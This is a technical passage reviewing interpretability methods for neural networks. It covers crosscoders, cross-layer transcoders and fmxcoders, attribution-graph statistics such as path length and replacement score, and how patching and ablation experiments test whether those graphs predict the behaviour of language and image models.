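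The result is less favourable to the crosscoder if both methods get the same amount of compute. A crosscoder feature has weights for all 18 layers, so a crosscoder with 10,000 features takes as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with 10,000 features each, or 180,000 features in total. In large training runs, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

The crosscoder did best when Lindsey and colleagues counted active features over the whole model, so that a feature that persists across layers counted once instead of once per layer. By this count, it needed far fewer active features than the SAEs combined to reach the same reconstruction error.

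This is good evidence that the layers hold a lot of redundant information, but it doesn't explain the redundancy. The crosscoder would need fewer features whether the layers passed a value along, computed it jointly, or each derived it separately from the same token. When the researchers limited each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss improved fairly steadily as the window widened from one layer to all 18, so the redundancy has no obvious range.

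Weakly causal crosscoders needed three to four times as many features as acausal ones to perform equally well. Their compute efficiency fell between that of the SAEs and that of the acausal crosscoder. Part of the gap probably arises because an acausal feature's encoder can combine evidence from every layer, including later ones where a concept may be easier to detect, whereas a weakly causal feature's encoder reads only one. If so, the acausal crosscoder's better loss comes partly from using information that the model has not yet computed at the earlier layers, so it is not a reason to prefer that design for causal explanations.

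### Features that change direction

A crosscoder's decoder weights show roughly how a feature's strength changes across layers. Lindsey and colleagues plotted the lengths of the decoder vectors for 50 randomly chosen features. Most peaked at one layer and weakened before and after it, sometimes abruptly but often so gradually that they had substantial weight in most layers. Cross-layer superposition would produce a gradual build-up, but the researchers point out that a feature computed in one layer and amplified in the next would too.

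Lindsey and colleagues also compared the directions of each feature's decoder vectors across layers. If the residual stream only carried a feature forward, its direction would stay the same. In the crosscoder, most directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially even between layers where the feature remained strong. Some features kept a steady direction, while others persisted throughout the model but changed direction quickly. The researchers took this as a sign that the residual connections do not simply relay these features.

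Their crosscoder for the two sides of a single MLP suggests one reason for the drift. For features about equally present on both sides, the directions before and after the MLP were only weakly correlated. MLPs may therefore relay many features in a different direction without changing what they represent.

Drift is evidence that some layer in between has written to the stream, but that layer need not have relayed the same concept. Suppose layer 4 represents "Copenhagen", layer 9 represents "Denmark", and the two always occur together in the training data. One feature could write the Copenhagen direction at layer 4 and the Denmark direction at layer 9, and its decoder would appear to drift even though the layers in between had looked up the country Copenhagen is in.

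### How many layers drive a feature?

In an acausal crosscoder, the layers that a feature writes to can differ from the layers that determine its value. *fmxcoders* compares the two with a pair of scores, using crosscoders trained on eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. For feature $i$,

$$c_i^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_l \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}\|}{\max_l \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}\|}, \qquad c_i^{\text{func}} = \frac{\sum_l S_i^{l}}{\max_l S_i^{l}}$$

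Norm coherence, on the left, measures how evenly the feature's decoder vectors are spread over the layers. Functional coherence, on the right, measures how evenly $S_i^l$ is spread over them. $S_i^l$ is the average proportional change in the feature's value when the crosscoder receives zeros in place of layer $l$'s activations. With eight layers, both scores range from 1 (a single layer) to 8 (all layers equally).

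For Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged above 7 but functional coherence averaged only about 2, which is the basis for the finding that one or two layers drive a typical feature.

The two scores differ in the same way for the pair of layers whose activations always agree. The encoder weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give identical reconstructions with identical decoders, so norm coherence is 2 in all three cases. Functional coherence is 1 for the first two encoders and 2 for the third, so it can distinguish encoders that have the same loss and decoder weights.

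An average functional coherence of 2 doesn't necessarily mean that two layers contribute equally. For example, if removing one layer lowers a feature's value by 70%, and removing any one of the other seven lowers it by 10%, the feature's functional coherence is $1.4 / 0.7 = 2$.

The zeros also go only into the crosscoder, after the model has finished running, so functional coherence measures which layers the crosscoder reads, not which layers the model uses. A low score is not necessarily a defect. Every feature of a weakly causal crosscoder scores exactly 1 because it reads only one layer by design. In a standard crosscoder, the problem is that the dominant layer may be late, and a researcher looking at the decoder weights would not notice.

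The proposed remedy, the fmxcoder, changes the crosscoder in two ways. It builds the weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared factors, so an update for one layer also affects the others. Training also randomly zeroes each layer's input, 5% of the time in the main version, but still requires the fmxcoder to reconstruct every layer. A feature that depends on one layer then fails whenever that layer's input is zeroed. Neither change alone raised functional coherence, but together they roughly doubled it.

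Features with higher scores tended to be more meaningful. In an fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, a feature for US states and cities scored 6.9, while one for digits scored 1.0. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each feature represented a shared meaning or a surface pattern such as punctuation. It classified 3,319 fmxcoder features as meaningful, compared with 405 for a standard crosscoder. The researchers caution that GPT-4o-mini is not always a reliable judge.

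Standard crosscoders also reconstructed activations less accurately than separate SAEs in all four models, and fmxcoders had 25–50% lower error than standard crosscoders. This does not contradict the result for the 18-layer model, where Lindsey and colleagues gave both methods the same total number of features. The SAEs in *fmxcoders* probably had more features in total than the crosscoders, because each layer had its own dictionary.

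However, a dictionary with higher functional coherence is not necessarily better. Without masking, fmxcoders still had low functional coherence but classified text better, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 81.9 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 73.0 with masking and 51.2 for the standard crosscoder. Masking also trains a dictionary for almost exactly what functional coherence measures, so some improvement in the score was to be expected. The results come from single training runs.

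The remedy may even weaken support for causal claims, because a feature that draws on more layers also draws on more of the later ones. An fmxcoder feature is better evidence that a concept is present across a range of layers, but it is no more informative about which layer produced the concept.

### Transcoders as substitutes for the MLPs

The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. A CLT with 30 million features, trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, had an error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token.

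The replacement model built from the largest CLT predicted the same next token as the original 18-layer model about 50% of the time. Agreement was higher for CLTs than for PLTs with the same total number of features. The test is demanding because an error in any layer can change the answer, but it measures only whether the outputs match, so the CLT for the Boolean network would score perfectly even though it leaves out a step.

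CLTs did not have the same advantage in an image model. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. CLIP splits each image into patches and adds a token that summarises the whole image. When they replaced the MLPs in all 12 layers at every token, one version of CLIP correctly classified 68.9% of ImageNet-100 images with a CLT and 70.1% with per-layer transcoders, compared with 80.4% for the original model. When they replaced the MLPs only at the summary token, both stayed close to the original.

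### Path length, completeness and replacement

Three further statistics describe the attribution graphs. The first, path length, is the average number of steps from the prompt's tokens to the output, with each path weighted by its influence. Ameisen and colleagues calculate it by cutting off the influence matrix at successive path lengths. They report an average of 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for PLTs with the same number of features.

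In the three-node graph where the output gets 0.2 of its input directly from A and 0.8 from A through B, the average path length from A is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 1.8$. If a dictionary leaves out B, the average falls to 1. This shorter average counts as an improvement whether B was a redundant copy of A or a separate step.

The other two statistics measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives a definition of each in words. In symbols, with $I_t$ for the influence of node $t$ on the output and $e_t$ for the share of that node's input that comes from error nodes,

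$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}, \qquad \text{replacement} = \frac{I_{\text{tokens}}}{I_{\text{tokens}} + I_{\text{errors}}}$$

Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from features and tokens, weighted by the node's influence. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes.

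The CLT and the PLTs scored almost the same on completeness (0.80 and 0.78), but the CLT scored much higher on replacement (0.61, compared with 0.37). Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from PLTs to a CLT improved these scores more than any other change in method.

The large gap and the small one are closely connected. If every node gets 80% of its input from features and tokens, completeness is 0.80 however long the paths are. But each extra step loses another 20% to errors, so the replacement score is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for paths of two steps and $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$ for paths of four. Applying the same rule to the reported averages gives

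$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

These are close to the actual scores of 0.61 and 0.37. With the CLT's path length and their own completeness, the PLTs would reach $0.78^{2.3} \approx 0.56$. The calculation is rough, because the published figures accompany example graphs for two different prompts, but it suggests that most of the CLT's advantage in replacement score comes from its shorter paths. Leaving out real steps would also raise a CLT's replacement score, so the score is not independent evidence that the short paths are right.

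Errors also distort the comparison of path lengths. A path that runs into an error node never gets back to a token, so it doesn't count towards the average. Long paths run into more error nodes than short ones, so the true difference between CLTs and PLTs may be larger than the gap between 3.7 and 2.3.

The scores are for complete graphs, but people read pruned ones. When Ameisen and colleagues counted pruned nodes as errors, completeness for one acronym prompt fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with the 55 kept by the default setting, and to 0.58 with 27.

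Other groups have repeated the comparison on open models. In their 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that CLTs had higher replacement scores than PLTs on GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B, even with roughly the same number of parameters, though the PLTs were "not dramatically worse". Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for CLTs on the same two models, although these CLTs explained only 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Completeness can be high despite sizeable reconstruction errors because an error lowers the score only if it affects later features or the output.

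Better reconstruction doesn't always improve a graph's scores either. In the 2025 review, skip transcoders reconstructed GPT-2's MLP outputs more accurately than ordinary PLTs but did not score higher on replacement. This is probably because the linear path also passes on errors from earlier layers, which helps reconstruction but lowers the replacement score. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, a dictionary with a slightly higher error than another (0.167 against 0.162) had better completeness and replacement scores.

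Training a replacement model to match the original model's output more closely can lower its replacement score. When skip transcoders in the 2025 review were trained further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's, the divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Because the statistics can rank dictionaries differently, a good result on one is weak evidence about the others, and even weaker evidence about the steps the model takes.

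### Why a short path is ambiguous

The CLT's graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" merged the PLTs' chain of seven Copenhagen features and omitted their interaction with Denmark features. Two different situations can produce a short path like the one in this graph.

Two hypothetical models both start with 1 unit of Copenhagen in the residual stream. In the first, the MLP in layer 2 detects Copenhagen and adds another unit. In the second, the MLP in layer 2 detects Copenhagen and writes 1 unit of Denmark, then the MLP in layer 3 detects Denmark and adds 1 unit of Copenhagen. Both models end up with 2 units of Copenhagen.

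A CLT can reproduce either model with one feature that reads layer 1. For the first model, the feature writes a unit of Copenhagen at layer 2. For the second model, it writes a unit of Denmark at layer 2 and a unit of Copenhagen at layer 3. In both graphs, a single step leads from this feature to whatever later reads Copenhagen. The CLT has merged redundant copies in the first case and hidden an interaction in the second. If a researcher erased Denmark after layer 2, the second model would lose its extra unit of Copenhagen, but the CLT would still predict it.

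The decoder vectors give some evidence of which case applies, because the feature writes only along the Copenhagen direction in the first case and also along another direction in the second. This evidence is not conclusive, since a new direction can also represent the same concept, as the drift in crosscoders suggests. The difference is also easy to miss in the graph, where an edge sums everything a feature writes on the way to its target.

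The longer PLT path is also ambiguous. It suggests that MLPs in several layers wrote something related to Copenhagen, because each PLT has to reconstruct its own layer's output. But all the earlier copies are still in the residual stream, and if they always occur together, a PLT feature can read any of them. The seven features could form a real chain, in which each layer responds to the one before, or all seven layers could be responding to the same early signal.

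### Activity in early layers

If CLTs tend to replace later steps with early features, their early layers should have unusually many active features. Lange and colleagues tested this by training a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 small with matching settings, including 10,000 features per layer and a loss summed over all layers. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers. The PLTs had similar numbers in every layer, so the imbalance doesn't come from GPT-2's activations alone.

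They then measured attribution in Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries that other researchers had trained. For several dozen prompts, they added up the positive edge weights in each graph by the layer of the source feature. The running total grew at a roughly constant rate from the first layer to the last with PLTs, while nearly all of it came from the first two layers with the CLT.

The Gemma comparison is less controlled, because different groups trained the two dictionaries by different methods. The meaning of "source layer" also differs. A CLT feature that reads layer 1 may write a vector that stands in for the layer 15 MLP's output, and the total still assigns that contribution to layer 1. A CLT that only merged redundant copies would therefore also attribute much to early layers.

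*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B and reports the share of each feature's decoder weight that goes to layers after the one it reads. For features whose encoder did not line up with any single MLP neuron, the share was generally above 0.8. In late layers, a group of features that did line up with a neuron had a share of around 0.5. These features are more likely to represent something the MLP at their own layer computes. A high share is less informative for early features because they have many later layers to write to. A feature in layer 2 of a 16-layer model that wrote equally to every available layer would have a share above 0.9.

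How strongly active features concentrate in early layers varies between models. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports that the CLT for Qwen3-8B had the most active features in layer 16 of 36, with an average of 14.4. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of active features had a correlation of 0.85 with how hard each layer was to reconstruct using a fixed number of features per layer. A CLT trained with JumpReLU on the same model also peaked at layer 16. The surplus of active features in the earliest layers looks like a milder form of the imbalance in GPT-2, in addition to a real difference in difficulty between layers.

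Chatzoudis and colleagues calculated how much of each layer's reconstructed MLP output in vision CLTs came from features at its own and each earlier layer. For image patches, most of it came from features at the same layer, with a little from neighbouring layers. For the summary token, it came from features throughout the network, including several early layers. The patch results show that a CLT's features can contribute mostly to their own layer even though the design lets them write to every later layer. Two of the three types of CLT in that work fixed the number of active features per layer. This prevents active features from concentrating in early layers, but early features could still have supplied most of the later layers' output.

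## Patching and ablation tests of predicted effects

Researchers can use an attribution graph to predict the effects of changing one of its features. If features for "Analytics" lead to the output "DAG" through features for saying "A", then suppressing the "Analytics" features should weaken the features for saying "A" and make "DAG" less likely. Testing such predictions in the original model gives stronger evidence than measuring reconstruction errors or path lengths. How much stronger depends on how the intervention is done, and removing even one cross-layer feature is not straightforward.

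### Removing a feature that writes to many layers

A PLT feature writes to one MLP output, so a researcher can subtract its contribution there and let the model recompute everything after that point. A CLT feature can write to many MLP outputs, and an edge in the graph adds up these contributions. Subtracting the feature at one layer therefore tests only part of an edge, but subtracting it at every layer can remove the same effect more than once, which Ameisen and colleagues call double counting.

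In a small example model, the residual stream contains A = 1. The MLP in layer 2 writes B = 2A, and the MLP in layer 3 reads B and writes C = 3B, so B is 2 and C is 6. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can reproduce both outputs with one feature that reads A and writes 2 units of B at layer 2 and 6 units of C at layer 3. The CLT predicts that removing this feature would leave both B and C at 0.

Suppose a researcher removes the feature by subtracting its decoder vectors while the model runs. At layer 2, B falls from 2 to 0. Layer 3 then receives 0 and outputs 0, but the researcher still subtracts 6, so C falls from 6 to −6, a drop of 12 instead of 6. The excess can grow over more layers.

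Double counting doesn't happen in a second model, where layer 3 doesn't use B and computes C = 6A directly from the stream. The outputs are the same as before, so the CLT can be identical. Subtracting at both layers correctly brings B and C to 0.

Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching to avoid the problem. They run the model without changes and record its MLP outputs. They subtract the feature's contribution from the recorded outputs over a chosen range of layers, hold the MLP outputs in that range at the resulting values, and let the model compute normally after that range. If the range is layers 2 and 3, this sets B to 2 − 2 = 0 and C to 6 − 6 = 0. The table gives the final value of C in the two models.

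| Intervention | Layer 3 computes C from B | Layer 3 computes C from A |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting at layers 2 and 3 during the run | −6 | 0 |
| Constrained patching at layers 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained patching at layer 2 only | 0 | 6 |

In the second row, C is 0 in both models because the researcher set it to 0. In the third row, the range ends at layer 2, so layer 3 can respond, and the two models give different results.

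The range therefore can't cover every layer, because the researcher would then be setting all of the MLP outputs and would learn nothing about how the model reacts. A long range also overwrites real effects, so no single range captures the whole effect of a feature. With a range from layer 1 to layer 5, for example, a change that reaches layer 3 can't influence the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5, which stay at their precomputed values. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off as the range approached layer 13 and then to shrink, since a longer range stops those later features from responding.

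Iterative patching instead allows effects to spread inside the range. After changing one feature, the researcher recomputes the dictionary's later features from the altered stream, writes their new values to it, and injects the final state back into the model. For example, if a PLT feature at layer 3 reads B, removing B switches that feature off and eliminates its contribution to C, which constrained patching over both layers would have left in place. However, the dictionary rather than the model computes everything within the range, so errors accumulate each time features are encoded and decoded. Ameisen and colleagues consider constrained patching a better check on individual edges because it limits indirect effects.

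### Direct edges and knock-on effects

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, and Ameisen and colleagues also hold them fixed in their interventions. This makes the results easier to compare, but it makes a direct edge almost certain to pass the test.

Suppose a source feature has an edge of 1.2 to a target feature. If a researcher subtracts everything the source writes up to the target's layer, the target's input falls by 1.2, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge. The input would fall by the same amount even if both features were arbitrary directions with no role in the model. The result can differ only if the subtraction stops at an earlier layer and the MLPs between that layer and the target respond to the change.

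Knock-on effects test whether the graph is right. If the graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting some word, then suppressing A will suppress B "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it. But C or the word could still stay unchanged, which would show that the graph is wrong.

This creates a difficulty specific to cross-layer features. In the first small model, a PLT graph would show A leading to B and B leading to C. The CLT's single feature writes C directly, so its graph shows an indirect effect as a direct edge from that feature to whatever reads C. Patching layers 2 and 3 would confirm that edge whatever the model does. Ending the range at layer 2 makes the test informative again, but a researcher would have to suspect that something happens between the layers to choose that range.

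In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues tried several ranges for each group of features and reported the one that suppressed the output most. This is a reasonable way to find an effect, but it makes the test more likely to succeed than if they had fixed the range in advance.

### Ablating every feature on 20 prompts

To test the graphs more systematically, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts, ablated every active feature one at a time, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence score, which counts all paths to the output, predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output, which in turn predicted it better than the feature's activity. Multi-step paths in the graph therefore contain information about the original model that a list of strongly active features lacks.

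For pairs of features, they then compared the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph with the relative change in the later feature's activity after they ablated the earlier one. They applied each ablation from the feature's own layer to two layers after it, a range they describe as arbitrary. The average Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. It would be 1 if the pairs with more predicted influence always had larger effects. In the examples they plotted, few pairs had high influence and no effect, or the reverse.

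The correlation is encouraging, but it combines easy and hard predictions. When the later feature is only one or two layers away, the patch largely determines the result, which is also why direct edges are almost certain to pass. When it is farther away, the layers in between have to carry the change forward. A single correlation over all pairs doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from each kind.

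The correlation also ignores the sign of an effect. Influence scores use absolute values, so the researchers took the absolute value of each measured change too. A graph in which one feature excites another would score just as well if the first feature actually suppressed the second by a similar amount. Because the correlation uses only ranks, the predicted effects could also all be several times too large without changing it.

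### How fast the two models diverge

A more demanding test compares the local replacement model as a whole with the original. Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in both models and made the same change to each at one token position. They subtracted each model's normal activations from its altered ones to find the net effect at every later layer, then compared the results.

The researchers used three kinds of change: adding a direction that a feature reads, adding a random direction, and altering a feature from an earlier layer. They consider the last the most realistic. A random direction may barely matter to the model, while the replacement model is most sensitive to the directions that features read.

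One layer after the change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that both effects point in the same direction. If the error is relative to the effect in the original model, it depends on the similarity $c$ and on the ratio $r$ of the predicted effect's length to the real one's:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

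With $c = 0.8$ and equal lengths, this gives $1 + 1 - 1.6 = 0.4$, which matches the reported value. (A prediction 60% as long would give the same error.) Predicting no change would give an error of 1, so the replacement model's prediction one layer later is much better than that, but it already points about 37 degrees away from the real effect. For the largest dictionary, the similarity at this distance ranged from roughly 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer.

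The discrepancies between the replacement model's predicted effects and the original model's responses compounded over further layers. The predicted direction became gradually less accurate, while the predicted size could become very inaccurate. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the original model's activations more accurately, but their predictions were worse in size and slightly worse in direction.

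Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalisation explains much of the error in predicted size. The original model divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's length, but the local replacement model keeps that number fixed. Suppose a change doubles the length of the stream from 10 to 20. The original model divides by 20 and passes on a vector of the usual length, while the replacement still divides by 10, so its next layer receives a vector twice as long. The same thing can happen at each later layer.

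CLTs and PLTs performed similarly, with broadly similar cosine similarities. PLTs had a lower squared error one layer after the change, but in the largest PLTs the errors then built up slightly faster, so the CLT did better after several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that a CLT may benefit from shorter paths, which give errors fewer chances to compound. These results count against the idea that cross-layer features make a replacement model generally less faithful, but they don't show that CLTs keep intermediate steps. The comparison averages over many changes to whole activation vectors, so a model could do well on it while mispredicting the few interventions that isolate a skipped step.

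These results look much worse than the correlation of 0.72, and they seem at odds with the many case studies in which interventions worked as expected. Part of the reason is that the tests define success differently. Predicted effects can be ranked correctly even when their sizes are far off. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed a whole group of similar features, checked whether the effect went in the predicted direction, and chose the most effective range of layers. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation "very coarse". Their graphs predict the effect of any feature at any layer on any other feature, and these much finer predictions become unreliable many layers downstream.

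### The same test in an image model

*DifFRACT* repeated the pairwise test on FLUX.1[schnell], which generates images from text by gradually removing noise. The researchers used PLTs for the model's first 16 blocks, which keep image and text information in separate streams. From each of 86 graphs, they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, ablated them one at a time in the original model, and measured the effect on the other 29, giving 870 ordered pairs per graph.

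The average Spearman correlation was 0.68 for graphs that explain an image feature and 0.55 for those that explain a text feature. Individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Features with similar predicted influence could differ in their measured effects by a factor of ten or more, especially when the predicted influence was low or moderate.

These correlations are lower than 0.72, but the test was harder in one respect. The researchers subtracted a feature's contribution at a single layer and position, then let the rest of the model run, including attention, so a direct edge could fail if the change altered where the model attended. The graphs came from the project's own case studies and are not a random sample. The test also provides no evidence about cross-layer features, because a PLT feature writes to only one layer and can't be double counted.

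*DifFRACT* also tested whether attribution graphs help in choosing which features to change. FLUX tends to make stop signs red even when the prompt asks for a white one. The researchers suppressed a "red" feature and three others, and generated 240 images for each method of choosing those three. The requested colour appeared in 82.1% of images when the three came from the attribution graph and in 76.7% when they were the features most often active along with the "red" feature, a difference that was not statistically significant. The main advantage of using the graph was that the object was destroyed less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%. Because features chosen by correlation alone were almost as effective at changing the colour, a successful intervention is only modest evidence for the graph used to choose it.

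### Predicting which feature will change an answer

Researchers usually label a feature from the text on which it is most active, but Shi and colleagues point out that a network need not use a feature that fits its label well. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of informal research notes, gives an example in which two CLT features are active on the word "green" when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Their descriptions look alike, but suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect. The second feature mostly connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it does change the answer when the question asks for the hex value of green.

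The researchers wanted to know whether such connections predict effects more generally. They ranked each feature's connections with a measure that Ameisen and colleagues had introduced. For a source feature $i$ and a target feature $j$, it is

$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}$$

where $V_{ij}$ is the fixed weight between them through the residual stream, and $z_i$ and $z_j$ are their activities. The fraction is the source's average activity, counting each token in proportion to how active the target is. Without it, the list would include features with a large weight between them that are never active together. For these the fraction is 0, so the connection drops out.

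In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked similar-looking features by how likely each was to change the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. There were ten groups of three to five features, and only one feature in each group had this effect. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average. With only the texts on which each feature was most active, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes made little difference (0.446), while adding its downstream connections instead improved the score to 0.381. With all three kinds of information, Claude scored 0.355.

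The usual descriptions therefore barely helped to tell these features apart, though the researchers had picked groups with similar descriptions. Connections helped more, which suggests that the dictionary's weights reflect something about how the model uses its features. But ten groups is a small sample, and even the best score is closer to chance than to a perfect ranking. The measure also leaves out connections that run through attention.

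### Editing a fact and comparing the graphs

All of these interventions change features from the dictionary. Another option is to change the model's weights and check whether its attribution graph changes accordingly. Friedman and Song (2026) did this in *Circuit-Diff* with MEMIT, an editing method that makes small changes to the weights of several MLPs so that a model answers one factual question differently. For example, they edited Gemma 2 2B to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then used the original model's CLT to build a graph of the edited model and looked for features that had appeared or disappeared.

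The changes appeared in plausible locations. MEMIT had edited layers 3 to 10, and new features appeared in layers 7 to 10 at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", with more at the end of the prompt. Some of the new features were active on text about Rome or ancient Romans, while features for Paris and French history disappeared. This shows that the graph reflects a known change to the model. It is weaker evidence about how the edited model arrives at "Rome", because features that read the residual stream after the edit would pick up the new information whether or not they helped produce the answer.

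To test whether the features mattered, Friedman and Song used constrained patching in the unedited model on 24 edits. They compared the features selected by the edit with equally large sets of the most influential features in the graph, the most active features, and random features. The edit-selected and most influential features both did much better than the most active or random ones. Patching the top 5% of edit-selected features raised the new answer's logit by 9.98 relative to the average token, compared with 5.90 for the most influential features. The two sets suppressed the old answer about equally, with drops of 42.4 and 41.3. When they kept only features that changed more on prompts about the edited fact than on prompts about unedited facts, the most influential features suppressed the old answer more (35.3 against 24.8).

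For suppression, the ordinary graph identified the important features about as well as the edit did. But these effects were measured on large groups of features, using the strength and range of layers that worked best for each group. A logit drop of more than 40 is far more than is needed to change an answer, so it shows that the features can control the output, but not that they normally do so in the way the graph describes.

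The edit also made the CLT a worse match for the model. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 and completeness by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on related, unedited facts, so the graph is least complete on the edited fact, where the researchers know what changed. The scores probably fell because the CLT still predicts the old MLPs' outputs, so whatever the edited MLPs add ends up in the error nodes. Further training of the CLT on the edited model did not restore the replacement score.

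### Separating a shared step from a chain

If a CLT feature writes to layers 5 and 6, the two layers may be computing one feature in parallel (cross-layer superposition), or layer 6 may be using a result from layer 5. Ablating the feature at both layers can't distinguish these cases, as the second row of the table shows. Ablating layer 5 and layer 6 separately can't distinguish them either, because the output may depend on both layers in each case.

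The informative intervention is to cut the connection between the layers. A researcher removes layer 5's output from the input to layer 6's MLP, leaves it in the stream for every other component, and measures what layer 6 then writes. Layer 6 still makes its contribution if the layers work side by side, but that contribution shrinks or disappears if they form a chain. In the two small models, cutting the connection from layer 2 to layer 3 leaves C at 6 in the model where layer 3 reads A and reduces it to 0 in the model where layer 3 reads B.

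A drop in layer 6's contribution does not show that layer 6 performs a separate step, because it may only be amplifying what layer 5 wrote. If the two layers write in nearly perpendicular directions, layer 6 is not just adding more of the same vector. But crosscoder results suggest that MLPs sometimes pass on the same information in a new direction, so the researcher also needs evidence about what the intermediate direction represents. One way to get it is to insert a different intermediate value, such as Sweden in place of Denmark, and check whether layer 6's output changes to match.

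The cut is easy in the Boolean network, where every value has its own direction. In a language model, directions overlap, so removing one from a layer's input also removes a little of many others. Removing everything layer 5 added avoids picking a direction, but it gives layer 6 an input unlike any it received in training.

The Boolean network also shows why intervening only on the CLT's own features isn't enough. On the input traced earlier, the correct values are $e = 1$, $h = 1$ and $i = 1$, and the CLT produces them with a single active feature. Suppose a researcher subtracts what this feature writes at layer 0 and lets layer 1 respond. Both $e$ and $h$ fall to 0, layer 1 computes $\text{ReLU}(0 - 1) = 0$, and the answer changes as the CLT predicts. The CLT passes the test even though it leaves out a step and the network's response could have contradicted its prediction. Erasing $e$ alone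 exposes the mistake, but the CLT has no feature for $e$ alone. To find such an error, a researcher needs a candidate for the intermediate step from another source, such as a PLT or a classifier trained on the activations.

### Strength, compensation and unfamiliar activations

Setting a feature to zero often has little effect on a model's output. Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to give features negative values to change the answer, even though these features are never negative in normal use. If a feature with value 2 writes $2d$ to the stream, setting it to zero subtracts $2d$. Multiplying it by −1 subtracts $4d$, and multiplying it by −5 subtracts $12d$, six times the feature's original contribution.

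They suspect this is necessary because their interventions capture only part of the mechanism. Many features in a graph play similar roles, so suppressing one leaves the others in place. On the acronym prompt, the group for saying "D" as the first letter had six features, while the group for saying "A" as the second letter had only one. Multiplying the "A" feature by −1 had only a minor effect on the output, and a clear effect required a factor of −5. Constrained patching also misses part of a feature's effect because it covers a limited range of layers. It also leaves the dictionary's errors unchanged, and these may hold some of the same information.

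These reasons are plausible, but using a factor of −5 weakens the evidence. A large effect at −5 shows that the model responds to that direction, but not how much the feature contributed at its normal value. If the effect were proportional to the change, an ordinary ablation would produce a sixth of it, but a threshold in a later layer could reduce that to zero. *DifFRACT* used even stronger interventions, up to a factor of −80 in the colour experiment. Reporting the effect at several factors, including zero, would make it easier to tell a normal contribution from a response to an extreme input.

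Conversely, a feature can matter even if removing it changes little. When a component stops working, others may compensate, as late MLP layers partly did in the model that McGrath and colleagues studied. Suppose a feature adds 10 to a logit, and removing it activates a backup that adds 8. Ablating the feature then lowers the logit by only 2. The attribution graph can't predict the backup's response because it includes only what was active on the original prompt. Constrained patching prevents MLPs inside the patched range from compensating, but not those after it. Ameisen and colleagues add that a mechanism can be worth identifying even if the output doesn't strictly need it, particularly when several mechanisms work in parallel.

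Miller and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that common measures of a circuit's faithfulness were highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model. For cross-layer features, researchers must also choose the range of layers to intervene on. A failed prediction may mean that the edge is wrong, that another component compensated, or that the intervention pushed the model into a state where it behaves unusually. A prediction is stronger evidence for the edge if it holds over several ranges of layers, at moderate intervention strength and on realistic activations.

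### How independent the test is of the dictionary

A critic could object that these experiments are circular, since the researcher builds a substitute for the model, finds features in it, and then tests the explanation by changing those same features. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, respond that the test keeps some independence because the effects come from the original model, and a substitute that misrepresented the original would tend to predict effects that don't occur. They add that this reduces the circularity without removing it, because the features still belong to the transcoder.

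How independent the test remains depends on what the researcher measures. Measuring a direct edge under frozen attention leaves almost no independence. If the researcher measures a later feature beyond the patched range, the original model computes the activations, but the dictionary's encoder still determines which changes count. Measuring the model's output probabilities avoids this dependence on the dictionary. Even then, a model with frozen attention is not quite the original, because it can't change where it attends in response to the intervention.

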